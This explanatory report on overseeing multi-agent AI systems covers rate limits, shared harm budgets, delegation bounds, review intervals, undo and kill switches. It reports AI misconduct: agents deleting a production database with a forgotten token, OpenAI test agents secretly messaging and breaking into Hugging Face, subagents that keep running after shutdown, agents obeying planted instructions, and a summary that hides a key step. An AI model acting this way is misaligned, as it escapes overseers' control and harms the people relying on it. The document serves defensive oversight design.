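actions in $t$ seconds. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter, draws this bound as a straight line that the sender's running total can't cross.

A cap on actions per clock minute still allows large bursts. With a cap of 60, an agent could take 60 actions in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next. If each action instead uses a token from a bucket that holds ten and gains one a second, the agent can take at most 12 actions in those two seconds.

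### From tolerable harm to a rate limit

To choose $r$, the supervisor first decides on a harm budget $H$, the most harm they could accept from one incident. If each action does at most $h$ of harm and the reaction time is $T$, the agents can do at most $h(b + rT)$ before a stop takes effect. This is the exposure formula with a burst added. Setting it equal to $H$ gives

$$r = \frac{H/h - b}{T}.$$

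Suppose the budget is $5,000, an action can do $50 of harm, the bucket holds ten tokens and the reaction time is 90 seconds. The budget covers 100 harmful actions. Ten could come in the initial burst, which leaves 90 for the 90 seconds, or a refill rate of one token a second. With a bucket of 100 tokens, the burst alone could use up the whole budget, and no refill rate would be safe.

The software team takes ten actions a second, so this limit of one a second would slow it to a tenth of its speed. It could keep its full speed if the reaction time fell to nine seconds. It may be more practical to limit only the actions that could do $50 of harm. If those are the irreversible ones, which the team takes about once every 12 seconds, the same limit would rarely delay it.

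The $50 has to be the most damage one action can do, not the average, and $T$ should be a slow but realistic reaction time. If the reviewer needs ten minutes to respond at night, the limit falls to nine actions a minute.

A bucket also keeps refilling, so it limits only the harm done before someone reacts. If nobody notices the problem for an hour, one action a second can do about $180,000 of harm. The supervisor therefore needs a limit on the total as well.

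*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) derives such a limit from the chance of harm. Let $p$ be the chance that a step causes the harm, $s$ the chance that a step ends the run for any reason, and $\varepsilon$ the largest acceptable chance of harm over the whole run. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $p/s$, the largest safe number of steps is

$$K_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1 - \varepsilon s/p)}{\ln(1 - s)} \right\rfloor.$$

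If one step in 10,000 causes harm, one in 100 ends the run, and the supervisor accepts a 0.5 percent chance of harm, the limit is 68 steps. A subagent that takes 30 actions a minute would reach it in just over two minutes. The formula assumes that the chances of causing harm and of ending the run are the same at every step, which may not be true if an agent behaves differently as it nears the limit.

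### One shared limit for the whole team

If each of the 20 subagents gets its own bucket that starts with ten tokens and refills at one a second, each can take 100 actions in 90 seconds. Together they can take 2,000 actions and do $100,000 of harm, 20 times the budget, although every subagent stays within its limit.

All 20 subagents should therefore draw on one bucket. Dividing the allowance among them would waste whatever the idle ones don't use. A small burst allowance of ten tokens would also give each subagent only half a token, which isn't enough for a single action. With one token each, every subagent could act only once every 22.5 seconds.

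Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents whose owner could tolerate $250,000 of losses in a trading day. Each agent had a rate limit and could spend up to $50,000 per order. When a warning about rising prices made buying attractive to all the agents at once, these per-agent limits failed in all 300 runs, and the owner's exposure averaged 2.4 times the tolerance. At the same tolerance, per-agent limits were safe for ten agents, but with 1,000 agents the exposure reached 48 times the tolerance.

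The alternative was a shared ledger, a running account of how much the agents could still lose in total. Before each purchase, the software reserved part of the remaining budget, and it refused the purchase if too little was left. Exposure stayed within the tolerance in every run and averaged about half of it, regardless of the number of agents. Reserving the money first prevents two agents from both seeing the last $50 and both spending it.

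A circuit breaker that halted all the agents once losses reached the tolerance did worse than the ledger. Exposure reached 1.03 times the tolerance when the breaker received loss data immediately, and 2.2 times when the data was delayed by 5% of the simulated period.

The shared ledger also blocked useful work. It allowed ordinary purchases before the price warning but only 14 percent of those the warning prompted. Once the budget was spent, later purchases had to wait for it to refill, so one faulty group of agents could block the others. In a test of this problem, an unaffected group completed 48 percent of its work under a single shared budget, but 89 percent when each group also had its own budget within the shared one.

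These results come from a simulation in which the agents were built to react to the same signal. Real agents plausibly do so too, since they often run on the same model and read the same files. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also examined records from a public security test in which agents with different tasks came across the same planted instruction. On average, 84 percent of them took the same outside action.

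Budgets should also track use across agents that delegate to one another. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that the possible harm can't grow from one agent to the next if each agent has no wider access than the agent that delegated to it and the budget counts what the whole chain has already used. Restricting access alone doesn't guarantee this.

### Prices instead of counts

A limit on the number of actions doesn't work when a single command can delete a database, as happened at PocketOS. A limit strict enough to prevent such a command would also stop nearly all ordinary work.

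A token bucket can handle this if the tokens stand for harm instead of actions. The bucket in the example above would hold $500 and gain $50 a second, which again allows at most $5,000 of harm in 90 seconds. If an edit to a file under version control counts as $1 of harm, the team can make ten a second and use only a fifth of the refill. An email to a customer might count as $50. If deleting the production database counts as $100,000, the bucket can never hold enough tokens for it, so the agent has to ask a person.

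Mohammadi and Bindschaedler price each action by the loss likely to remain after any recovery, so a cancelled draft order is priced much lower than a signed long-term contract. They estimate this loss pessimistically, so that the actual loss should exceed the estimate only 5 percent of the time. In a simulation that mixed refundable and final transactions, this pricing allowed 1.8 times as much business as a cap on the full value of every order. The ratio fell to 1.2 when the types of transaction were more alike.

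The prices have to come from outside the agent, because an agent that has followed a planted instruction could label a nonrefundable payment as refundable. In the simulation, such false labels led to losses above the tolerance in 77 percent of runs. If the software can't identify an action, it should charge the highest price that could apply. A script is hard to price because the damage it could do depends on what it can access, so the supervisor may have to restrict that access first.

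Setting the price too low is much more dangerous than setting it too high. At half the correct price, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32 percent of runs, with no warning from the ledger. At four times the correct price, the agents could do only 5 percent of the business they proposed, which someone would soon notice. Even if each price is correct on its own, losses can exceed the tolerance when one event makes many of them harder to recover. This happened in 59 percent of runs when the simulated price warning also cut the share that the owner could recover from 75 to 25 percent.

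*CASEL* (2026) uses a similar running total of estimated harm for a single agent. It proves that the expected harm from actions the agent takes directly stays within the budget, but only if each estimate is at least as high as the true expected harm. Estimates that are right on average don't guarantee this, because an agent could use most of its budget on actions whose harm is underestimated.

Another approach is to charge an agent for the access it holds, even when that access goes unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) suggests a base price per minute of 1 unit for permission to read, 3 to write and 9 to administer. The price rises as the agent gets closer to a dangerous combination, such as holding private data while reading untrusted text and being able to publish. An agent can't buy the full combination, whatever its budget. Subagents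 share their parent's budget, which refills at a steady rate up to a cap, like a token bucket.

In an illustrative example, a planted instruction makes an agent collect private code and try to publish it. The agent gets access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each before the budget runs out. The rule against the combination blocks both attempts to publish. The budget alone would not have prevented publication, because publishing the code takes seconds.

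| What the limit counts | Where it works well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | All actions could do similar harm | One action can destroy everything |
| Loss after recovery | Someone can estimate the loss | The estimates are too low, or many losses become harder to recover at once |
| Access held over time | The danger grows the longer an agent has access | The damage takes seconds |

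### What else to limit

A limit on harm depends on estimates that may be wrong, so the supervisor also needs simpler delegation bounds.

| Bound | Failure it addresses | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Access scope | An agent reaches something the task never required | Misuse of what the task does require |
| Spending | An agent repeats an expensive step or buys too much | Destructive actions that cost nothing, such as a deletion |
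| Lifetime | A subagent keeps running after its orchestrator has stopped | Anything it does before the deadline |
| Number of copies | A task starts more agents than anyone expected | Harm from a single fast agent |
| Depth of delegation | Subagents start subagents of their own | A very large team with only one layer |
| Expiry of authority | An agent still has access that it no longer needs | Harm while the access is valid |

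Limits on access probably matter most, because an agent can't take an action it has no access to, however fast it works. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to summarise the open issues in one code repository. The task needs two read-only tools, but a common type of GitHub access token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. The same paper also cites a study in which six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30 percent of cases.

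Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing access at every step of delegation and checking it again before each privileged action. Otherwise, an agent that can't delete a database may ask another agent to delete it, and the second agent may treat the request as legitimate. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem.

Layered restrictions can protect against a mistake in any one layer. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, then adding restrictions on files, network access, request rates and spending. According to the paper, OpenAI's Codex can offer a fully automatic mode because its sandbox limits the possible damage. Tighter restrictions also reduce what the agent can do, so the aim is the tightest set that still lets it finish the task.

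Spending limits are easy to enforce because providers already measure usage. They mainly protect the budget and do little to prevent other damage, because a destructive command can cost almost nothing to run.

Limits on how long agents run, how many copies they start and how many layers deep they delegate matter most when agents can start other agents. Reid and colleagues recommend time limits so that abandoned subagents shut down automatically, and caps on the number of subagents, their requests and the resources they use. *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, the documentation for the open-source agent framework OpenClaw, lists default limits of five active subagents per agent and five layers of delegation. The sample configuration stops each run after 900 seconds, but a timeout of zero removes this limit.

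If every agent used its full allowance and nothing else limited the total, there would be $5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3{,}125 = 3{,}905$ subagents across five layers. With two layers there would be 30. OpenClaw also limits simultaneous runs, but one copy of its documentation applies this limit to each session that starts subagents, while the other mentions a global limit. The possible total depends heavily on which is right, so anyone who uses such a system should find out what it is.

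Permissions that expire unless someone renews them are especially useful to a slow supervisor, because the agent loses access if the supervisor does nothing. Parkinson and colleagues call each temporary grant a lease. In their example, permission to read lasts up to an hour and permission to write up to 20 minutes, after which the agent returns to a small set of basic permissions. The system that issues the access tokens has to enforce the time limits, and a request already in progress may still finish after the permission expires.

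These limits work only if every route to the outside world passes through the software that enforces them. A coding agent can get around them if it finds a forgotten token, as the PocketOS agent did.

### How much freedom to leave

Within these bounds, the supervisor still has to decide how much to leave to the agents. The economist Bengt Holmström studied this problem in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984), where a principal relies on an agent who knows more about the decision but wants a somewhat different outcome. The principal can't use payments to correct the difference, so he decides in advance which choices to permit.

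Suppose the right amount to spend on a task is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Only the orchestrator knows the right amount, and it always wants to spend $20 more. The supervisor wants to minimise the average squared difference between the amount spent and the right amount.

A cap of $c$ changes the orchestrator's choice only when the right amount is above $c - 20$. The best cap equals the average right amount in those cases:

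$$c = \frac{(c - 20) + 100}{2}, \qquad \text{so } c = 80.$$

The orchestrator should therefore be free to spend anything from $0 to $80. The typical error (the root mean square) is then $17, compared with $20 without a cap and $29 if the supervisor ignores the orchestrator's information and always spends $50. If the orchestrator's bias toward overspending were only $5, the best cap would rise to $95. If the bias were $50 or more, the orchestrator's information would be of no use, and the supervisor should set the amount.

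Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek worked out more general conditions in *Optimal Delegation* (2008). They found that letting the agent choose freely within a single interval is best when the agent and the principal want similar enough things. Otherwise, the principal may do better to also forbid some options in the middle.

The example assumes that the supervisor knows how the agent's aims differ from their own, that this difference stays the same, and that the supervisor keeps to the limits. It also treats the decision as a single number. Language-model agents often don't fit these assumptions. They may know less than the supervisor about what matters, a planted instruction can change what they pursue halfway through a task, and actions as different as editing a file and deleting a database can't be treated as points on one scale. The theory is therefore a good argument for free choice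 within fixed limits, but it can't determine where the limits should be.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a design in which the owner sets the most access an agent may have, and the agent chooses within that limit after seeing what each option costs. They leave open whether agents will choose cheaper options when they see the prices, so the limits have to hold even if agents ignore the prices.

### Should large swarms be illegal?

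In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) argues that governments should outlaw large swarms of agents. He thinks a person can stay in the loop only with a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten", and that even a team of people could not keep track of more. His main example is a test of about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately. By his account, they found a way to exchange some 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.

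Davenport's limit of ten subagents is based on judgement rather than an experiment, and it is higher than the two to five that practitioners recommend. Even with this limit, the reviewer could not review every action, because ten of the software team's subagents would still produce 25 times as many actions as the reviewer can read.

The number of agents is a poor measure of danger for much the same reason that the number of actions is. A thousand agents that can only write formal proofs in a sandbox can do less harm than one with access to a production database. A legal limit on the number of agents would also need a rule for counting them, or a company could avoid the limit by running 100 agents as ten separate teams.

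Davenport's concern is still reasonable, because more agents can do more harm when a boundary fails. In the Hugging Face case, the agents escaped an environment meant to contain them. A cap on their number would have left fewer to take part. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation also shows that limits on individual agents can become unsafe as a team grows. A shared budget solved this problem in the simulation without limiting team size, but only because no agent could act outside the ledger.

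Some want supervisors to spend less time on individual actions and more on the limits. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an opinion piece by the software vendor Unless, argues that people should decide on a boundary in advance, have the system enforce it and keep a record of what happens inside it. The poor results of approval prompts support this view. But a boundary can't cover a danger that nobody anticipated, and someone still has to check whether the boundary works.

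*Black Hat* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, recommends using AI for frequent, reversible security tasks and requiring human approval for actions that could cause disruption or irreversible damage. It also advises giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. The approval rule seems better than a fixed limit on the number of agents because it ties the amount of human review to the possible harm.

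None of these limits is enough when agents belong to different owners, since each owner controls only its own budget. Ten companies could each run a small, well-supervised team of agents and still flood the same market or website together. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues that safety will depend on the environment that agents share. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) suggests dividing responsibility among institutions with different powers, as markets do. But most of the websites and services that agents use have no common gateway, as an exchange does, where anyone could limit the agents' total activity.

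## When should agents pause, and what can be undone?

Agents should pause before any irreversible action. How often someone should review the rest of their work depends on how much effort a review takes and how much work an undiscovered fault would waste. Between pauses, agents can work at full speed as long as the supervisor can still discard their work before it affects anyone else. Once the effects have spread, undoing the work usually restores only part of what was there before.

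### How often to review

Suppose a review costs $c$, faults arise at a rate of $f$ an hour, and each fault wastes $v$ an hour until a review finds it. If someone reviews the work every $T$ hours, the reviews cost $c/T$ an hour. A fault is equally likely to arise at any moment between two reviews, so on average it goes unnoticed for $T/2$ hours. The total cost per hour is

$$C(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{fvT}{2}.$$

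Longer intervals make the first term smaller and the second larger. The cost is lowest where the derivative, $-c/T^2 + fv/2$, equals zero, which gives the best interval:

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{fv}}.$$

If a review costs $20, an agent makes 0.1 faults an hour and each fault wastes $100 an hour, the best interval between reviews is two hours. The total cost is then $20 an hour, half for reviews and half for waste. The interval only has to be roughly right, because reviewing every hour or every four hours would raise the total to just $25 an hour.

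Engineers who run long computations use nearly the same formula to decide how often to save the computer's state. Young published it in 1974 and Daly refined it in 2006. If saving takes $\delta$ hours and the machine fails once every $M$ hours on average, the best interval is about $\sqrt{2\delta M}$ hours. For a machine that takes five minutes to save and fails once a day, that is also two hours.

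A review can miss a fault in an agent's work, though, whereas a crash is obvious. If each review has a 50 percent chance of finding a given fault, the average fault lasts $1.5T$ instead of $T/2$. The best interval in the example then falls to about 70 minutes, and the total cost rises to $35 an hour.

The formula also leaves out review capacity. If a review takes 20 minutes, checking all 20 subagents every two hours would take more than three reviewers. A single reviewer could check each subagent only once every 6 hours and 40 minutes, which would raise the cost per subagent from $20 to $36 an hour.

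The two-hour interval can be far too long when harm grows quickly. Suppose a fault wastes money at a rate that starts at $100 an hour and doubles every ten minutes. The best interval is then about 42 minutes, at a total cost of $41 an hour. A supervisor who reviewed every two hours would lose nearly $1,200 an hour.

The formula is useless for irreversible harm. A later review can't reduce the loss, so the best choice according to the formula would be never to review.

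### Where to put the pauses

A supervisor can place pauses by time, amount of work, stage or consequence.

| When the agent pauses | Where it works well | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every two hours | Faults waste a steady amount per hour | A fast agent can do a great deal in two hours |
| Every 20 commands | Agents work at different speeds | One command can start a script that does thousands of things |
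| After each stage of a plan | An early mistake would spoil later stages | The agent can do harm within a stage |
| Before a payment, deletion or message | The action is hard to undo | Someone has to recognise such actions in advance |

If the software team's agents paused every two hours, they would take 72,000 actions between pauses, while a pause after every 20 commands would stop each subagent every 40 seconds. The end of a stage is usually a more convenient time to pause, because a reviewer can judge a finished design more easily than a half-rewritten file. None of these pauses reliably prevents irreversible harm, so the team also needs pauses before consequential actions.

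These actions can be hard to recognise. Shi and DiFranzo note that a browser agent can see a button marked "submit" without knowing that it starts a formal process or changes who can read a record. They recommend that the agent pause just before such a step and show exactly what will change and whom it affects.

In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose writing the pauses into a specification that also lists the agents and their tools. In their sample, an agent that wants to write a note must always wait for a person's approval. Any agent may also request a review during the run, and the orchestrator may start one if it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. Separate software enforces the pauses in the specification, so an agent can't simply ignore them.

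Requested reviews can catch problems nobody foresaw, but only if the agent or the orchestrator notices something is wrong. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was confident enough to act without asking. Requested reviews are therefore a useful addition to fixed pauses but a poor replacement for them.

In tests on three applications, Luo and Leon-Garcia's prototype averaged 1.3 to 9.3 pauses per run, or from about one every 13 tool calls to one every three or four. A script approved every request, so the tests show that the software can pause agents but not that people can keep up with the requests. At the same rates, the software team would produce 46 to 173 pauses a minute for a reviewer who can handle 12. A specification for a fast team has to require pauses for far fewer actions.

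### Keeping fast work provisional

A supervisor can hold back the effects of an agent's work instead of stopping the agent. The simplest way is to give the agent a disposable, isolated copy of the files or database. The copy has to be completely separate from the live project. In the case of the 48,000 deleted files, the test copy contained links to it.

Software can also collect an agent's changes and commit them together, so that either all of them take effect or none do. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for a whole task. The agent edits a private copy, and its outgoing messages and requests wait in an outbox. Before anything leaves, the software checks the complete set of changes and how each result led to the next.

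This can reveal problems that checks on single actions miss, such as a message containing a secret key that the agent read in a log several steps earlier. In its developers' tests, Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows before they did harm, while methods based on existing defences stopped 14. The median rollback of changes to the private copy took about four milliseconds.

The outbox is most useful for actions that nobody can take back. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions into those that software can reverse, those it can delay, and those it can neither reverse nor safely run early. An agent that books a trip can reserve the hotel immediately, because it can cancel later, perhaps for a fee. The confirmation email waits until the whole booking has succeeded. The researchers tested several methods on 500 emails that should never have gone out.

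| Method | Emails that went out |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring the agent's saved state and continuing | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong category | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix did not succeed by blocking everything. Two older designs that held emails back also sent none of the emails that should have been stopped, but they needed more code for each tool. The last row shows how much the results depend on the person who classifies the actions.

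Delaying a message holds up an agent that needs the reply to continue. Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions will either both happen or both not happen, because the second may fail after the first succeeds.

A supervisor can also delay an action to allow time for objections, as Railway does when it waits 48 hours before a deletion. The reviewer doesn't have to decide on routine actions, but an action goes ahead if nobody objects, even if nobody has reviewed it. The delay must therefore be longer than the reviewer needs to clear the backlog. After one hour of the software team's work, the reviewer who reads 12 actions a minute needs 49 hours to catch up, so a 48-hour delay would end before they had read everything.

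### From draft to release

The software team could combine these methods when it replaces the outdated date component. Suppose the new component changes how the program stores invoice dates.

Each subagent works on its own branch, with a copy of the database that contains invented customers. When a test would send an email or charge a card, it calls a stand-in service instead. The stand-ins matter because many teams rely on a review at the merge, when new code joins the shared program. Shi and DiFranzo point out that this review comes too late if a test has already called an outside service or a command has exposed a secret.

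The orchestrator then combines the 20 branches into one candidate and runs the tests again, since edits that work separately can fail together. The reviewer sees all the changes and accepts or rejects them as a whole.

The new version first goes to 5 percent of customers. For now, it stores each date in both the old and the new format, so the team can return to the old version without converting any data. Invoices wait in an outbox for an hour before going out, so if the new version produces 200 an hour, someone who spots a wrong date can still stop the latest 200.

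After a week without problems, the team releases the new version to everyone. They pause again before deleting the old-format dates, because the old version can't run without them.

| Stage | What the team can still undo | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | All edits, by deleting the branches | The time and money spent |
| Merge | The change to the shared program | The effects of automatic jobs that the merge has started |
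| Release to 5 percent | The new version, and any invoice in the outbox | Invoices that customers have received |
| Deletion of the old dates | Only what a backup contains | Anything missing from the backup |

### What rollback and compensation leave behind

A compensating action is a new action that offsets one that a rollback can't reverse. If the flight in the Atomix example falls through, the software cancels the other reservations in reverse order of dependence. The traveller may still have to pay the hotel's cancellation fee, so compensation doesn't always restore the original situation.

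Some effects can't be undone by either method. After a leak of customer records, the company can replace exposed passwords and ask the recipient to delete the data, but it can't be sure that no copy remains. The recipient of a mistaken email may act on it before the correction arrives. A robot can return to its starting position, but that doesn't repair anything it broke on the way.

A rollback can also remove work that people wanted to keep. Restoring a shop's database to its state two hours ago deletes two hours of real orders along with the agent's mistake. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) reports that a user of the coding agent Aider lost their own unsaved changes when they undid a bad edit. A user of another agent, Kilo Code, found that its "revert" function undid the main agent's edits but not its subagents'. A supervisor of several agents therefore needs to know whose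 changes a rollback covers.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that, before a change goes live, supervisors test the recovery procedure and identify any irreversible effects. A saved copy of the instructions or files may not be enough to restore the old version, which may also need compatible data and tools.

### Experiments with undo

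The clearest evidence that undo helps agents comes from STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a team of agents built to repair faults in cloud services. Before each attempt, STRATUS records the state of the system. One agent then runs up to 20 commands. STRATUS scores the result by the number of alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. If the score is worse than before, or the system has crashed, another agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest.

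The researchers tried three versions on 13 simulated faults, all with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Version | Faults repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Several attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Several attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Retrying without undo helped with only one more fault, apparently because failed attempts left the system in a worse state. Undo gave each new attempt a clean start. The test was small and the model is now old, but a difference of six faults out of 13 is large enough to take seriously.

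STRATUS makes undo easier by restricting what the agents can do. It moves files to a backup instead of deleting them, and it refuses actions that it can't reverse. Only one agent may change the system at a time, so if the software team used the same design on a shared system, it would have to give up much of its parallel work. Undo also can't erase the worse service that customers experience during a failed attempt. In one illustration from the paper, the severity score rises from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15.

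An agent can't decide what to undo unless it knows what has happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated business tasks, such as renewing a subscription. Two small open models completed 83.5 percent of the tasks under normal conditions. When the server completed an action but the confirmation never reached the agent, the models recovered in only 46.7 percent of the trials they could otherwise complete. Simple retrying produced a duplicate, such as a second charge, in 53 percent of trials.

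Newer models did not solve the problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed 79 percent of the tasks normally, but with simple retrying they recovered in only 21 percent of such trials. The best remedy was to make every server recognise and ignore repeated requests, which raised the recovery rate to 97 percent and eliminated the duplicates.

Recovering from a failure halfway through an action was harder. On four tasks with several steps, retrying never worked, even with protection against duplicates. Checking the state first solved only one of the four tasks, which raised the recovery rate to 26 percent. Often the agent couldn't see the unfinished change or had no permitted way to repair it.

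Reports from real use are discouraging too. Hapuarachchi collected 128 public reports of recovery mechanisms in agent systems. The run recovered fully in 19 cases, recovered partly in 54, and failed to recover in 45; the outcome was unclear in ten. Rollback achieved a full recovery in only one of 15 reports. Most reports came from public bug trackers, and few people file a bug when undo works, so these counts can't be read as failure rates. Hapuarachchi also found no coding agent with built-in compensation for actions that had already affected outside systems, so customers who need that will probably have to build it themselves.

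### Does deferred review only move the work?

When people stop watching each step an agent takes, the checking moves elsewhere, which Shi and DiFranzo call the "reduced-supervision paradox". Someone has to set the agent's permissions beforehand, and someone has to establish afterwards what it did. Some of this work may fall on customers or colleagues who never used the agent but have to prove that it made a mistake.

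They also warn that a short summary can hide the most important step, as the billing subagent's report did, and that the agent that did the work may also explain and approve it.

The objection is strong in the software example. If each of the 20 subagents edits 14 files, the reviewer must check 280 files at the merge. At two minutes per file, the review takes more than nine hours. A reviewer with a deadline will be tempted to read the summary instead.

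The best reply is that a reviewer can check the work late and still do so before it has consequences. Keeping the work provisional makes this possible. It also gives the reviewer evidence that the agent did not write, because software can list the changed files, rewritten tests and waiting messages directly from the isolated copy and the outbox. The reviewer can skip abandoned attempts that left no trace in the result, so there is less to read than if they followed every step. Shi and DiFranzo do not want constant approval either.

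This reply addresses the concern about hidden steps better than the concern about labour. Someone still has to classify the actions correctly and read the 280 files, or decide which ones are safe to skip. A team that leaves those hours out of $c$ will underestimate how long a review takes and may start more subagents than it can check.

A waiting period does little for people outside the team. A traveller whose booking an agent has changed can't object then unless someone tells them about the change. Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each consequential action an identifier that the people affected can use to find out who is responsible and ask for a correction.

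## What is needed for a stop order to arrive in time?

A stop order arrives in time if an alarm quickly reaches someone authorized to act on it, and the order then reaches every agent and everything the agents have already started. The slowest part is usually waiting for a person to see the alarm and decide. Giving agents authority that expires unless someone renews it limits the damage when no order comes. Agents also need a safe point at which to stop, because stopping some tasks halfway causes harm.

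### A time budget

Stopping an agent takes five steps. The table gives illustrative times for each step in the software team's case, both with the reviewer at the screen and at night.

| Step | Reviewer at the screen | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software detects a problem and raises an alarm | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Someone with authority sees the alarm | 10 seconds | 25 minutes |
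| That person decides to stop the agents | 30 seconds | 10 minutes |
| The order reaches every agent | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Software cancels pending actions | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Total | 90 seconds | 35 minutes 50 seconds |

At night the team could take 21,500 actions before the stop takes effect, compared with 900 during the day. Making the three software steps instantaneous would cut 50 seconds, which is more than half of the daytime delay but only about 2 percent of the night-time delay. A pager that woke someone after five minutes instead of 25 would prevent 12,000 actions.

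The software steps matter more when agents are faster. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) calculates that an agent making 100 calls a second can make about 6,000 unauthorised calls if withdrawing its permissions is delayed by 60 seconds.

People also hesitate because a mistaken stop wastes work. Suppose a pause would waste $200 of work, while a real fault would do $20,000 of damage while someone investigated it. Pausing is then worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 1 percent chance of being real. Few people can judge such a small chance at three in the morning, so it makes sense to have a circuit breaker pause the agents first and let a person decide whether to resume. In the night-time example, this would cut the reaction time to 50 seconds, but only for problems that the software can detect.

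### Eight weeks at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face by about 700 OpenAI agents is an extreme example of delay. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed unauthorised messages between agents and forbidden internet access in late May 2026, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July.

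Knight Capital's staff had not read the warnings, but OpenAI's staff read the June alarm, traced it to the running test and decided the test did not need to stop, as Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. After the outage, the company took the affected service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for that response were not aware of the messages between agents or their significance.

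Because nobody connected these warnings, the reaction came 23 days after the June alarm and about eight weeks after the first sighting. A faster kill switch would have saved almost none of that time. A supervisor also needs to know where all the copies of an agent are to stop every one. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible, but they found another copy and stopped it only on 29 July.

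OpenAI has since set time limits for the steps that took weeks. Its monitors, which now read the reasoning of many more agents under test, should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also developing a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers, and tools to halt every test of a given type across the company. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that OpenAI will set clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

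The most useful change is probably the new default, under which staff would have to pause the test unless they could show that the alarm was false. In June, they let it continue because they saw no need to stop it. Still, the two half-hours add up to an hour, during which the software team would take 36,000 actions. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the intrusion. That is encouraging, but the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how quickly it would notice a different kind of problem.

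### Agents that outlive their orchestrator

A stop order has to reach every agent. Stopping an orchestrator ends one program, but its subagents may be running on other machines with their own credentials. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that starts 50 subagents, each with an access token valid for an hour. The operator notices that the orchestrator has begun to introduce security flaws and shuts it down. The subagents become what Deochake calls zombie agents, which continue to change and release code until their tokens expire.

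The obvious remedy is a recursive shutdown, which stops an agent, the agents it started, and all their descendants. A program outside the team should keep the list of agents and stop them directly, so that the agents don't have to pass the order on. If each agent finishes a 40-second command before it reads its messages, an order that passes through three layers can take two minutes to reach the last one. An orchestrator that replaces failed subagents might also mistake a stopped subagent for a failed one and start another.

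Even a direct order may not stop an action that has already begun. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the controls in six widely used frameworks for building agents. In all six, at least one kind of action could still take effect after the framework reported the run as cancelled. Whether an action did so depended on details an operator would hardly notice, such as whether a tool ran in a separate thread.

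Pausing had a similar gap. Five of the frameworks can pause to ask for approval before an action, but in all five, another action from the same step could run during the pause. Khan tested one of them, LangGraph, on 1,000 randomly generated workflows. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran during the pause, while none of the 694 actions due later did. The gap may rarely matter in ordinary use, because models working on a set of realistic retail tasks made their changes one at a time.

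Actions can also remain pending outside the agents. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a controller that receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's token and detects that its process has ended. But the agent had already made a reservation and queued a message. Another worker can still read that message and turn the reservation into a purchase.

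Zhu and Wang propose closing these routes in a particular order. The system first stops issuing new permissions for the cancelled task, so that no agent can delegate further. Each outside service then blocks late actions from that task, and the system accounts for every queued message, scheduled job and reservation. In their tests, a scheduled action still took effect after the task was cancelled, even when the system had also stopped issuing permissions. The action failed once the service itself blocked late actions.

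If a worker serves both a cancelled task and a valid one, shutting it down would interrupt the valid task, but leaving it alone might let the cancelled task continue through it. Zhu and Wang's system lets the worker continue only under the valid task's permission. If information is missing, the system reports that the result is indeterminate instead of assuming after a timeout that everything has stopped.

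Khan's remedy also works outside the agents. Every action has to pass through a gate that rejects anything from a cancelled run. The gate blocked all the violations in his tests and added about a millisecond to each change. Like a spending ledger, it works only if no action can bypass it.

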